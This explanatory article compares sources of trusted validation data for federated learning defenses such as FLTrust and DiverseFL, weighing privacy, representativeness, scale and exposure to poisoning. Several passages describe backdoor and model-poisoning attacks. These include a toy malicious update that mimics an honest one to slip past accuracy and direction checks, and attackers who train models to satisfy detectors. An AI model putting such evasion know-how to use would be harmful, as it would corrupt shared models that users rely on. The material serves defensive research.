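# Where a federated learning server can get clean validation data

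## Why a federated server needs trusted data and does not have it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many owners, without gathering that data in one place. A central server sends the model to its clients, which may be phones, other devices or institutions such as hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The technique dates from 2016, and *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes some of its uses since then. Google has used it to train models for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion, Apple has used it for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard, and other groups have applied it to hospitals' medical records and banks' fraud data.

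Because the server never sees the clients' data, it has trouble telling an honest contribution from a sabotaged one. Many proposed defenses give the server a small clean dataset, called trusted data, and score every contribution against it. The quality of this dataset limits how well such a defense works, and a company that has promised not to collect its users' data has no obvious place to get one.

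### One round of training

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, suggests the next word as its user types. After "I love you" it might offer "and", "too" and "so much". *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes how Google trained a small neural network of 1.4 million parameters for this job on users' phones.

A round starts when the server picks some phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, and sends them the current shared model, known as the global model. Each phone trains it on text that its owner has typed, about 400 sentences on average, which shifts the parameters so that the words the owner really typed become more probable. The phone then returns its client update: the difference between the parameters after training and the parameters it received. Once 100 to 500 updates have arrived, the server averages them and adds the average to the global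 model. A phone with more sentences counts for more. If w stands for the global model's parameters, g_k for the update from phone k, n_k for the number of sentences on that phone and N for the total across all K phones in the round, the basic rule is

w_new = w + (n_1/N)·g_1 + (n_2/N)·g_2 + … + (n_K/N)·g_K

The next round starts from w_new. Gboard's model converged after 3,000 rounds, which took four to five days. Over that time, 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences.

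### What a malicious client can do

That rule does not check whether a phone trained honestly, or whether it trained at all. Poisoning means tampering with the data or the updates so that the trained model misbehaves. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training examples on a client and lets training run as usual, from model poisoning, in which the attacker writes the update directly. Model poisoning is more dangerous because an attacker who controls the update can reproduce any effect of bad data and cause many others.

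Some attackers want the model to make more mistakes on all kinds of input. Others want a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's answer when a chosen trigger or kind of input appears. For example, an image classifier might label every green car a bird, or a keyboard might complete one sentence with a brand name and otherwise behave normally. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of the attacker's target inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer.

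In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) simulated a word-prediction system with about 80,000 participants, using Reddit posts. One malicious participant, selected in a single round, could plant a backdoor without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary text. Updates from honest participants gradually overwrote the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how common the trigger sentence was. The simulated server put no limit on the size of an update, so the result shows what plain averaging allows but is weaker evidence about a server with defenses.

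The server can't check a suspicious update against the sentences behind it, because those sentences stay on the phone. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's production system, in which even the engineers building a model cannot inspect individual training examples. The system uses an Android mechanism to check that a genuine device and a genuine app are taking part. That helps against fake clients, but the paper leaves open the case of someone who steers the model with a farm of real, unmodified phones.

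A server with no data of its own can still compare the clients' updates with each other. It can take the median of each parameter instead of the mean, or use a rule called Krum, which keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, object that the server still has no root of trust. Any client could be malicious, so the server has no trusted reference for judging updates. In one of their tests on handwritten digits, an attack designed against Krum raised the error rate of a Krum-trained model from 10% to 90%. Most rules of this kind also need the attackers to be outnumbered. Of the 17 well-known defenses that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked in *SoK*, 16 assume a cap on the number of malicious clients, usually just under half. The exception is FLTrust, which relies on a clean dataset at the server instead.

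Honest clients also differ from one another. Their data are usually non-IID, meaning that the distribution varies from client to client. For example, one person types in slang and another writes about court cases. A strange update may therefore come from an attacker or from somebody with unusual habits, and the server can't tell which by comparing it with the other updates. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025) points out that attackers can exploit this variety and that it weakens the standard defenses.

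### Two ways to use trusted data

Trusted data give the server an outside reference. Researchers use them in two main ways, and the survey of defenses in *PoiCGAN* (2026) includes both.

The simpler way is to test each client's update separately. The server applies the update to a copy of the global model and measures the copy's accuracy or loss on the trusted data. Loss grows as the model gives the right answers less probability. The server then drops or downweights the updates that do badly.

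The other way is to compare directions. A client update is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, so it can be treated as an arrow with a direction and a length. The server trains its own copy of the global model on the trusted data, just as a client would, to get a reference update. It then computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update and the reference, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposed. FLTrust sets negative cosines to zero and uses the result as the client's weight. It also rescales every update to the length of the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a huge one. Cao and colleagues ran FLTrust with under 100 trusted examples, which they call the root dataset. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies the same test in an image-classification system with 1,000 retained clean images. In that system,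 a client's influence depends only on the direction of its update, not on how many examples it trained on.

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates both tests. Suppose the global model has two parameters, predicts the right word in 15 of the server's 100 trusted sentences, and receives three updates from phones with equal amounts of text. The server's reference update is (4, 3), which has length 5.

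| Client | Update | Trusted sentences right after the update | Cosine with the reference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (3, 4) | 17 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| B, honest | (5, 0) | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C, malicious | (−12, −5) | 4 | −0.97 | 0 |

Plain averaging gives (−1.3, −0.3), which moves the model backwards, because C's large update outweighs the other two. The accuracy test and the direction test both catch C. The direction test sets C's weight to zero, so the weighted average of A and B is about (3.9, 2.2), close to the (4, 2) that the two honest phones would have produced alone.

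C's attack was crude, though. If the model had a third parameter that mattered only after one rare phrase, C could send (3, 4, 5), which copies A's honest update and adds a backdoor. If none of the 100 trusted sentences contains the phrase, C gets the same 17 correct answers as A and passes the accuracy test. The direction test gives C a weight of 0.68, which together with the rescaling only reduces the backdoor component of the average from 1.7 to about 1.0. Real attackers can evade detection deliberately. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained malicious models both to carry a backdoor and to satisfy the detector, and got past detectors based on main-task accuracy and on a form of cosine similarity.

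The tests can also reject honest updates. Suppose an honest phone, whose owner writes in a dialect missing from the trusted sentences, sends the update (−3, 4). The update's cosine with the reference is 0, so the server discards it, even though federated learning exists largely to learn from data like that phone's.

### The promise not to collect

The remedy for both failures is trusted data that look more like the clients' own. For a keyboard, the ideal would be a fresh random sample of what people type, checked by hand, but the operator has promised not to collect that data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of federated learning, in which each client's raw data are "stored locally and not exchanged or transferred". The data a server can easily get are less useful for judging updates than the clients' own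 data.

Keeping raw data on the phone is not enough for privacy, because the model updates it sends can reveal that data. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked federated training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, often in the right order. Operators have added three kinds of protection in response, and each affects what a server can do with trusted data.

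Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol in which every phone masks its update and the server can unmask only the sum of many updates. Bonawitz and colleagues report that the protocol's overhead limits each sum to hundreds of phones. Because the server cannot see individual updates, any defense that needs to score them has to find a way around this restriction.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a system releases. The limit is written epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Systems achieve it by capping each person's contribution and adding random noise. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) explains that secure aggregation alone is not enough, because even a sum of updates can encode an individual's data.

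An enclave is a protected part of a processor. The machine's operator cannot read its contents, but outsiders can verify what code it runs. Google now relies on enclaves for Gboard. Daly and colleagues describe a production system in which phones upload encrypted training data, and only programs that Google has published in advance, running inside enclaves, can decrypt it.

That last change weakens the old promise. In 2019 Avent and colleagues argued strongly against sending raw examples to an enclave, because a compromised enclave would then expose far more than if it received only updates. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known security limits. The new arrangement still gives the operator no trusted data, because Google's engineers cannot read the uploads and so cannot pick out a hundred clean sentences by eye.

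### Phones and hospitals

How hard this is depends on who the clients are. Avent and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, with very many personal devices, from cross-silo systems, with typically 2 to 100 known institutions. A cross-device population ranges from a million to ten billion devices, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in a given round. The server cannot address a particular device, each device will probably take part only once in a training task, and at least 5% of participating devices are expected to drop out mid-round.

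A server that coordinates eight hospitals is much better placed to get trusted data than one that coordinates millions of phones. It can identify each hospital, request a vetted sample from one of them under contract, and track each one's record from round to round. But a single bad client can also do it more harm. Avent and colleagues expect one attacker to matter little among millions of phones and enormously among a handful of institutions, although the Reddit simulation shows that one phone can matter too when the server doesn't limit the size of updates. Solutions for one setting often work poorly in the other, and a source of trusted data that suits eight hospitals may be useless for training a phone keyboard.

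### Four tests for a source of trusted data

Any proposed source of validation data raises the question of how much it reveals about users. Some sources collect nothing from users, some collect a few examples from people who agree, and some collect information with noise added at a stated epsilon. A source can also leak private information without collecting any data, if it extracts what the global model has learned from its clients.

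The scores are meaningful only if the trusted data resembles client data. Bonawitz and colleagues use the term proxy data for data of similar shape from a different source, and they give the example of Wikipedia text standing in for what people type on a phone. The mismatch between the two harms the dialect writer in the toy case and anyone whose phone receives a backdoor that the trusted sentences never trigger.

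A method also has to be feasible with millions of devices. It may ask every client to upload a sample, train an extra model or stay reachable for later questions, and phones do all of these poorly. Daly and colleagues found that in Google's older system, 6.5 million of the phones available for one Japanese language model received work at least once but never finished it, even though the work was just ordinary training. Any extra task has to fit into the same minutes when the phone is idle and charging.

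Exposure to poisoning is the easiest test to forget, because calling data "trusted" seems to imply that it is safe. Public websites, volunteers' samples and client-trained generators all give outsiders some way to influence what goes into the dataset. An attacker who does this no longer has to evade the server's check, because the server will compare everyone else's updates against data the attacker chose.

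## Data the provider makes or already owns: the FLTrust root dataset

The simplest way to protect users' privacy is to collect no validation data from them. Instead, the provider's staff produce some examples, check them and keep them on the server. Cao and colleagues used this approach in FLTrust, which they presented at a security conference in 2021. They assumed that a provider can get about 100 clean examples of its task without much trouble, and later papers make the same assumption.

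The provider would collect the examples by hand. For digit recognition, it can hire people to label some digits. For next-word prediction, Cao and colleagues cite Google employees typing on Gboard as a precedent. They concede that a poisoned root dataset may defeat FLTrust, but they think a provider can avoid one cheaply because the method needs so few examples. The clients do no extra work, whether they are a million phones or eight hospitals, but the server must be able to see individual updates. It is unclear whether 100 examples made in an office resemble the data on the clients.

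### How the root dataset affects the global model

FLTrust's weighting and rescaling fit into one formula. If g_0 is the reference update that the server gets from the root dataset and g_i is the update from client i, the global model changes by

g = [ s_1·(|g_0|/|g_1|)·g_1 + … + s_K·(|g_0|/|g_K|)·g_K ] / (s_1 + … + s_K), where s_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0))

The bars denote the length of an update, and s_i is the client's trust score. The root dataset affects the aggregation only through the reference update g_0, which determines how much each client's direction counts and how far the model can move in one round. The average does not include g_0.

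Cao and colleagues tested adding g_0 to the average with a full trust score of 1 on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Without an attack, the error rose from 5% to 7%. Under an attack designed against FLTrust, it rose from 6% to 94%. Their explanation is that the root dataset is small and may not match the clients' data, so giving its update full weight reduces the honest clients' influence.

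The root dataset is also a poor substitute for the clients' data. A model that Cao and colleagues trained on the root dataset alone got 21% of the test digits wrong, against 5% for FLTrust. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar gap for a newer defense that relies on trusted images. Training on 1,500 trusted images alone gave 60.9% accuracy, while federated training with a trusted set of the same size reached 91.3%, even though 60% of the clients had trained on deliberately wrong labels. A root dataset of 100 examples may be too small to train a good model but still large enough for FLTrust to recognize a client update that points in a bad direction.

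### Where the experiments got their root data

For the FLTrust experiments, Cao and colleagues built the root dataset by pooling the clients' clean training data, drawing 100 examples uniformly at random, and removing those examples from the clients' data. The removal imitates a provider that collected its data independently. A real server could not draw its data this way, because it would need access to every client's private data before any attacker had tampered with it.

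A sample like this has the right mix of classes and also matches the clients in ways that are harder to arrange. One of the six test datasets contains phone-sensor readings from 30 people, each treated as a client. The root dataset then consists of readings from those same people, whereas a real provider would have readings from its staff. Another test dataset contains images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, divided among 40 simulated clients. Each client has 100 training images on average, so the server holds as many images as a typical client.

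With root data of this quality, FLTrust's error under attacks meant to degrade the model was at most four percentage points higher than that of plain averaging with no attack, across all six datasets. This is good evidence for the scoring rule, but much weaker evidence that a provider can make a suitable root dataset, since nobody in the experiment tried to make one.

### How many examples are enough

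Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on MNIST with non-IID clients. With 100 examples, FLTrust under attack performed about as well as plain averaging without an attack, and larger root datasets lowered the error only slightly. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* also found that the root dataset's size had little effect on the best accuracy or training speed.

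These results are for defenses that use trusted data to obtain a reference. A server that instead measures each updated model's accuracy on the trusted data gets a noisier measurement. If a model is right on 90% of all inputs, its score on n random examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). For 100 examples that is 3 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between 84% and 96%. Some of this noise cancels out when the server scores every update on the same examples, but an update that ruins one input in fifty still changes only about two answers out of 100. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 900 examples.

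Small random samples also miss whole classes. EMNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits and letters, has 62 classes. If all were equally common, the chance that a given class is missing from 100 random examples would be (61/62)^100, or about 20%, so the server would lack examples of about 12 classes on average. It would need roughly 440 random examples to have a 95% chance of covering all 62.

Staff who know the classes can do better by writing each character twice, which takes only 124 examples. But this requires a list of what to cover. A next-word model has thousands of words to choose from, the right one depends on the sentence before it, and nobody can list every kind of sentence that matters.

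### When the mix of classes is wrong

Cao and colleagues also deliberately biased the root dataset by taking a fixed share of its 100 examples from one class and spreading the rest evenly over the others. In a ten-class task, a 40% share leaves six or seven examples of each other class, and an 80% share leaves about two. The table shows the error rates when 20% of the clients are malicious and optimize their updates against FLTrust with full knowledge of the system, including the server's reference update.

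| Task | Same mix as the clients | 40% from one class | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), IID clients | 4% | 8% | 12% | 90% |
| Digits (MNIST), non-IID clients | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 14% | 16% | 90% | 90% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% |
| Phone-sensor activities | 5% | 6% | 9% | 48% |
| Cancer tissue images | 13% | 14% | 89% | 89% |

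An error of 90% in a ten-class task is no better than guessing. As the first columns show, FLTrust still mostly works when the root dataset is badly unbalanced, with 40% of its examples in one class. Beyond that, it can fail suddenly. On CIFAR-10 with an 80% share, the model is useless even without an attack. On the other tasks, the error without an attack stays between 5% and 16% at that level of skew, so the model fails only when it is attacked.

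A root dataset full of one class probably produces a reference update that mostly teaches that class. Honest clients with other data would then send updates that point in other directions and get low scores, which leaves less honest weight for an attacker to overcome. The MNIST results without an attack fit this account. When the whole root dataset came from one digit, the error was 34% with IID clients and 80% with non-IID clients, whose updates differ more from each other. The pattern is less regular under attack. At a 60% share, one attack raised the error to 89% with IID clients but only to 12% with non-IID clients.

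Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, ran a similar test on Purchase-100, a benchmark of shopping records with 100 classes. In their attack, compromised clients never communicate with each other. Each computes an honest update and pushes it backwards by an amount estimated from the global model's recent movements. With 20% of clients compromised, the results for FLTrust were as follows.

| Share of root dataset from one class | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
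|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73.9% | 8.8 | 65.1% |
| 30% | 71.5% | 10.0 | 61.6% |
| 50% | 68.5% | 10.3 | 58.3% |
| 70% | 61.9% | 14.8 | 47.1% |
| 90% | 60.2% | 17.1 | 43.1% |

The same attack lowered the accuracy of eight other defenses, none of which uses trusted data, by 17 to 69 points on this benchmark. Mouri and colleagues therefore recommend FLTrust to any provider that can collect a small root dataset, although they object that keeping client data on the server violates a basic principle of federated learning. But Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several updates, kept an accuracy of about 57% under the attack, ten points higher than FLTrust with a 70% skew in its root dataset. A provider whose root dataset is that skewed would do better with Multi-Krum.

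If 10 of the 100 root examples in this test come from one class, the other 90 leave at least nine of the remaining 99 classes with no example. It is therefore puzzling that FLTrust came within a point of plain averaging when there was no attack. This may be because the clients had IID data, so their honest updates were similar and a rough reference was enough. However, *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, which also used IID clients but only ten classes, calls coverage of every class the key requirement. The effect of a missing class probably depends on its share of the task and on whether some clients have data mostly from that class.

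The skew tests of Cao and of Mouri change how often each class appears but don't change the examples within a class. Five employees could write equal numbers of every digit and never cross a seven. There is less evidence about this kind of mismatch. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss paper reports that its method tolerates moderate shifts in the appearance of the trusted images, in tests where the attackers only flipped labels. *FedIDM* (2026), which compared defenses with 250 non-IID clients, found that FLTrust can degrade when the root dataset deviates from the clients' overall distribution.

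### The theorem and its residual error

Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far attackers can push the global model. Let w* be the best possible model and w_t the model after t rounds. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|w_t − w*| ≤ (1 − ρ)^t · |w_0 − w*| + 12αΔ/ρ, where Δ = σ·√(2/n)·√(d·ln 6 + ln(3/δ))

Here n is the size of the root dataset, d is the number of model parameters, α is the learning rate, and ρ describes how fast training converges. σ measures how much the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, varies from example to example at the best model. When training converges, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second remains as an error however long training runs, because n examples give only an estimate of the right direction.

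The residual error falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many examples, such as 400 instead of 100. Slightly less than that is enough, because ρ also improves with n. The error grows with roughly the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with 1.4 million parameters, the size of Gboard's early next-word model, and 100 root examples, Δ is about 224σ. Reducing it to σ would take about five million trusted examples. The size test shows that far fewer can work in practice, so the bound is useful for seeing how the error scales but not for deciding how many sentences to collect.

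The theorem holds even if every client is malicious, but its bound depends only on the root dataset, so it does not account for what honest clients contribute. In *Federated Art Chase*, when all ten clients carried a backdoor, FLTrust reduced the attack success rate only from 55% to 50%.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are also far from practice. It requires a loss function with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which the neural networks in most of the FLTrust experiments do not have. It also requires the root dataset and every client's data to be independent samples from the same distribution, which rules out non-IID clients and staff-made data that differ systematically from users' data. When the distributions differ, more data reduce the sampling error but not the mismatch, so even ten thousand sentences typed by employees could misrepresent how users write.

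### What papers from 2026 assume

Several recent papers keep FLTrust's assumption that the server has a root dataset, but make the dataset larger. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense called BR-DRAG and lists possible sources for its root dataset. The server may already have some relevant samples, an institution may own suitable data, or staff may manually verify samples that people have given with explicit consent. The paper also suggests regular audits to remove duplicates, suspicious samples and wrong labels.

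This list is reasonable for a group of hospitals but less useful to the operator of a messaging app, which uses federated learning because it has no such samples and has promised not to collect them. Xiao and colleagues don't test any of these routes in their experiments. Instead, they filter a pool of images with automatic tools and draw equal numbers from each class.

The server's "small" trusted dataset in BR-DRAG has 3,000 samples by default. Xiao and colleagues describe this size as consistent with typical choices such as FLTrust's, but FLTrust's default was 100. In BR-DRAG's experiments, the server's dataset is also more than twice the size of an average client's, since 40 clients share CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or about 1,250 each.

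BR-DRAG may need the extra data. In one test, its accuracy fell as the root dataset shrank from 6,000 to 2,000 images, whereas FLTrust gained little from having more than 100. A plausible reason is that BR-DRAG pulls each client's update towards the reference update instead of only reweighting it, so errors in the reference update directly affect the global model. Removing three classes from the root dataset also lowered BR-DRAG's accuracy, but it still did better than FLTrust did with a complete root dataset.

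*FL-OA* (2026), a defense for networks of smart devices, takes its root dataset from each benchmark's training samples, as FLTrust did. When the devices' data are non-IID, it builds the root dataset with the same kind of random class proportions, which the paper says is meant to keep the two statistically consistent. In practice, a provider can't copy the proportions of data it has never seen.

*Federated Art Chase* describes the more realistic case. Many companies train a model centrally before they involve any users, and they can keep some of the training data. Here the provider takes an image model already pretrained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and fine-tunes it on 40,000 sketches in ten classes. It keeps 1,000 sketches from the fine-tuning data, 100 per class, as the root dataset. Ten clients then train only the model's last layer on their own sketches.

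FLTrust cut a backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy on clean sketches. FLTrust slowed the backdoor but did not fully stop it. In the run with five malicious clients, the success rate was 3.0% after 40 rounds and still rising when training ended after 50. FLTrust never gave any client a trust score of zero, so malicious updates kept some influence in every round. Trust scores averaged about 0.4 for honest clients and about 0.2 for malicious ones.

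These results come from favorable conditions. The provider's and clients' sketches come from the same public collection, and the root dataset has the same distribution as the evaluation images. The paper acknowledges that this helps the defense. The attackers did not adapt to FLTrust, and each configuration ran only once.

A provider with plenty of representative data can easily spare a good root dataset, but it has less to gain from federated learning. The providers with the most to gain are those whose data least resemble their users'. In this case, the centrally trained model was already 97.5% accurate before any client took part. Fifty rounds of ordinary federated training raised accuracy on the clients' sketches, which the researchers had selected to be difficult, from 90.3% to 91.5%, but did not change accuracy on sketches like the provider's.

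### What staff can and cannot make

Handwritten digits are nearly ideal for staff-made data. Anyone can write one, the label is obvious, and the provider knows there are ten classes and can ask for ten examples of each. The main risk is too little variety in handwriting, which more writers would fix.

A provider can still make its own data for activity recognition. The phone-sensor dataset covers six activities, including walking, climbing stairs and lying down, and an employee can do all of them with a phone in a pocket. But few employees will be 80-year-olds, whose way of walking may be what the model is supposed to learn from its clients.

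Private messages are much harder. An employee can type 100 sentences in an hour, but knows that colleagues will read them. The sentences will probably include few quarrels, love letters or medical worries, and only the languages and dialects that people in the office speak. The provider also has no direct way to find out how skewed the sentences are. Cao and colleagues could set the skew to 40% or 80% because they had the clients' data to compare with. A keyboard company doesn't know what share of its users' messages are about illness, so it can't use the table to tell whether its root dataset is too skewed for FLTrust to work.

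Staff can't produce medical signals such as rare heart rhythms on request, and labeling them takes a specialist. A hospital that coordinates a federated project may already own suitable recordings, though they will reflect its own patients and machines. A company that makes heart-monitoring watches would have to recruit patients and ask for their recordings.

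## Samples given by consenting users: DiverseFL and its enclave

A provider that cannot imitate its users' data can ask users to share some of it. Even a few real examples could contain the dialects and heart rhythms that staff can't supply. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution* (Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in a defense called DiverseFL. Each client gives the server a small sample of its data once, an enclave hides the sample from the operator, and the server checks each client's updates against that client's own sample. Earlier work had put a small amount of shared data on the server, but used it to train the global model rather than to check clients.

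### Shared data as a training aid

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, tried to recover the accuracy lost to non-IID data even when every client is honest. They divided CIFAR-10 photographs among ten clients so that each had 4,000 images of a single class. Ordinary federated training reached about 44% accuracy, compared with 81% when every client had a mix of classes. They then had the server send all clients a shared dataset, with equal numbers of each class, to mix with their own images. With 4,000 shared images, 10% of the clients' combined data, accuracy rose to 74%.

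To explain why so little data helps so much, they measured how far each client's mix of classes is from the overall mix by adding up the absolute differences in class shares. If ten classes are equally common, a client with only one of them scores 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. As this distance grows, accuracy falls slowly at first and then steeply, from 74% at 1.44 to 44% at 1.8. Adding 4,000 shared images to such a client's own 4,000 halves its distance to 0.9, well below the range where accuracy falls steeply.

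No user contributed any of these images. Zhao and colleagues describe the shared dataset as separate from the clients' data and therefore not privacy-sensitive. In the experiment, it came from the same CIFAR-10 training set as the clients' images, so it was guaranteed to match them. A survey, *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021), considers such a dataset hard to obtain because a real server lacks information about its clients' distributions. *FedFMC* (2020) also cites legal and social barriers, and warns that a shared subset may favor some devices and make data poisoning easier.

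In *Hybrid-FL for Wireless Networks*, Yoshida, Nishio and colleagues (2019) have the server collect data from users who consent. They assume that fewer than 1% of clients would upload their data in return for money or a free subscription. In each round, the server asks a random tenth of the clients how much data of each class they have, how fast their connections are and whether they permit uploads. Some clients then train as usual, while some of the consenting ones upload images. The server trains its own copy of the model on the uploads and averages it with the clients' models.

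Yoshida and colleagues simulated 1,000 phones around one base station, ten of which allowed uploads. When most phones had images of about two classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 13.5% higher than without the uploads. The uploaded images were not enough to train a good model on their own. Yoshida and colleagues also noted that with a large enough incentive, so many people would upload data that the provider could drop federated learning altogether.

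Their simulation had no attackers. If one of the ten uploaders were malicious, it could supply about a tenth of the server's training data.

### How DiverseFL judges a client

DiverseFL uses its samples only to judge clients' updates. Before training starts, each client draws a small random sample from its own data, encrypts it and sends it to an enclave on the server. Before sending the sample, the client can verify that the enclave's code will use it only to compute reference updates and will never release it.

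In every round, the clients train the global model as usual. Meanwhile the enclave trains a separate copy on each client's sample, starting from the same global model and taking the same number of steps. The result is the client's guiding update, an estimate of what that client should send if it is honest. If z is the update that a client sends and g is its guiding update, the server accepts z when

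z · g > 0 and 0.5 < |z| / |g| < 2

The dot product z · g is positive when the two updates are less than 90 degrees apart. The second condition rejects updates that are much longer or shorter than expected, with limits of 0.5 and 2 in the experiments. The server averages the accepted updates with equal weights.

The dialect writer's honest update, (−3, 4), was at right angles to the server's reference, (4, 3), so FLTrust discarded it. If a few of this person's own sentences produce a guiding update of (−2, 4), the dot product is 22 and the ratio of lengths is 1.12, so DiverseFL accepts the honest update.

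A larger or better balanced root dataset would not have solved this problem. A pooled dataset gives one reference that points roughly in the average direction, and an honest client with unusual data can be far from that average however well the server estimates it. If each of ten clients has images of only one digit, the pooled reference improves the model's accuracy on all ten digits, while each client's update improves it on one at the expense of the others. Prakash and colleagues report that FLTrust usually performs better than defenses designed for IID data, but still performs worse on non-IID data than an ideal server that knows which clients are malicious.

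DiverseFL is more lenient than FLTrust towards an attacker who behaves almost normally. For example, the malicious client that copies an honest update and adds a backdoor sends (3, 4, 5). If its sample is clean and yields a guiding update of (3, 4, 0), the dot product is 25 and the ratio of lengths is 1.41. The server accepts the update at full weight, whereas FLTrust's weighting and rescaling would weaken the backdoor.

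### Results with clean samples

The original experiments had 20 clients, with training images sorted so that each client had only one or a few classes. In each round, five randomly chosen clients attacked, either by training on wrong labels or by reversing the sign of their updates. The samples contained 1% or 3% of each client's data. For the MNIST digits, 1% is 30 images per client, or 600 in total.

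On MNIST, DiverseFL came close to the ideal server's accuracy with 1% samples. On CIFAR-10, 3% was slightly better than 1%. The difference was clearer on CIFAR-100, where a 1% sample has only 25 images to cover a client's five or so classes. In a simpler test on MNIST, taking the median or a trimmed mean of the updates performed well below the ideal server even with no attack, because these rules discount unusual updates and every honest client's update is unusual when the data is sorted.

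In a revised version of the paper, Prakash and colleagues used 23 clients based on Raspberry Pi computers, five of them malicious throughout. They recorded the test values for ten honest and three malicious clients over 1,000 rounds of training on MNIST. The honest clients passed the direction test in every round. Of the malicious clients, which trained on wrong labels, two passed it in one round each and the third passed it in three.

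The separation is very clear, but the attack was crude. Training on flipped labels pushes the model away from what it would learn from the client's clean sample, so the two updates point in opposite directions. An attacker who mislabels 5% of the images would send an update much closer to the guiding update.

The backdoor test has a similar weakness. Clients with images of the digit 4 sometimes labeled them all as 9 and multiplied their update by four so that averaging would not dilute it. DiverseFL kept the backdoor's success rate low, and the older defenses did not. But an update multiplied by four will usually exceed the length limit of two, whatever its direction, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who stays within the limit.

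Prakash and colleagues also adapted FLTrust's convergence proof. Their error bound includes a term for the largest gap between one client's gradient and the average gradient, and larger samples do not shrink that term. The bound itself gives no real assurance. It is useful only if the error shrinks by some factor below 1 in each round. At the learning rate that the theorem requires, the factor is greater than

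√(1 − κ²/4) + κ(1 + c)/2

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the ratio of the loss function's smallest curvature to its largest, and c is the upper limit on the length ratio. Because c is more than 1, this sum always exceeds 1. For κ = 0.1 and c = 2, it is 1.15. The case for DiverseFL therefore rests on its experiments.

### Samples from phones

Gboard's early training used about 400 sentences per phone, so a 1% sample would be four sentences and a 3% sample twelve. Four sentences are too few to show much about how a person writes, and a guiding update computed from them could easily point away from an honest update. The operator could ask for more, but a 1% sample from each of the 1.5 million phones in that training run would already total six million private sentences.

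The computation is more manageable. Prakash and colleagues found that one enclave could compute guiding updates for several tens of clients in the time a client needed to train on one small batch. A round with 500 phones would need perhaps ten such enclaves for a model of similar size. But a phone will probably take part only once in a training task, so the operator would collect and store its sample to check a single update. A sample from a hospital that takes part in every round can be used to check far more updates.

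### Who volunteers

DiverseFL requires a sample from every client, which avoids volunteer bias in its references. People who refuse can't take part in training, so the global model learns nothing from their data and has the volunteer bias instead.

An operator could instead ask for volunteers, pool their samples and judge every user against the pool. This is easier to run, but it brings back the problem of using a single reference for everyone, and volunteers may differ from other users. For example, if 5% of users wrote in a minority dialect and were a fifth as likely to volunteer as everyone else, perhaps because they trusted the company less, they would supply about 1% of the pool, or one sentence in a root dataset of 100.

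The Hybrid-FL experiments don't measure this bias, because Yoshida and colleagues chose the uploaders at random. They also compared two ways of selecting uploads, one that balanced the classes and one that favored fast connections, and found little difference. They attribute this to having assigned connection speeds at random, which made the fast phones a random sample too. In a real city, connection speed probably varies with neighborhood and income. Money or a free subscription will also attract some people more than others.

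### What consent covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. A user who has agreed to on-device training has not necessarily agreed to upload raw sentences, so an operator would need to ask separately. The law still applies inside an enclave, because computing on personal data counts as processing it.

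Informed consent is hard to combine with random sampling. DiverseFL needs a random sample to represent the client, so people agree to share sentences they have not reviewed. If they could review the sample and remove sentences from it, they would probably start with those about quarrels and medical worries, which employees also fail to supply.

Withdrawal is a practical problem because the enclave uses the samples throughout training. Once a client's sample is gone, the server must either exclude the client or accept its updates unchecked. Messages also contain information about other people, and someone who shares a sentence about a friend's illness cannot consent for the friend. Hospitals have a similar problem because their records describe patients, who have not consented just because the hospital is willing to join a project.

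### What the enclave protects

The enclave prevents the operator from reading the samples as long as the hardware and the published code are sound. If either fails, the raw data leaks. Google has accepted this risk for Gboard.

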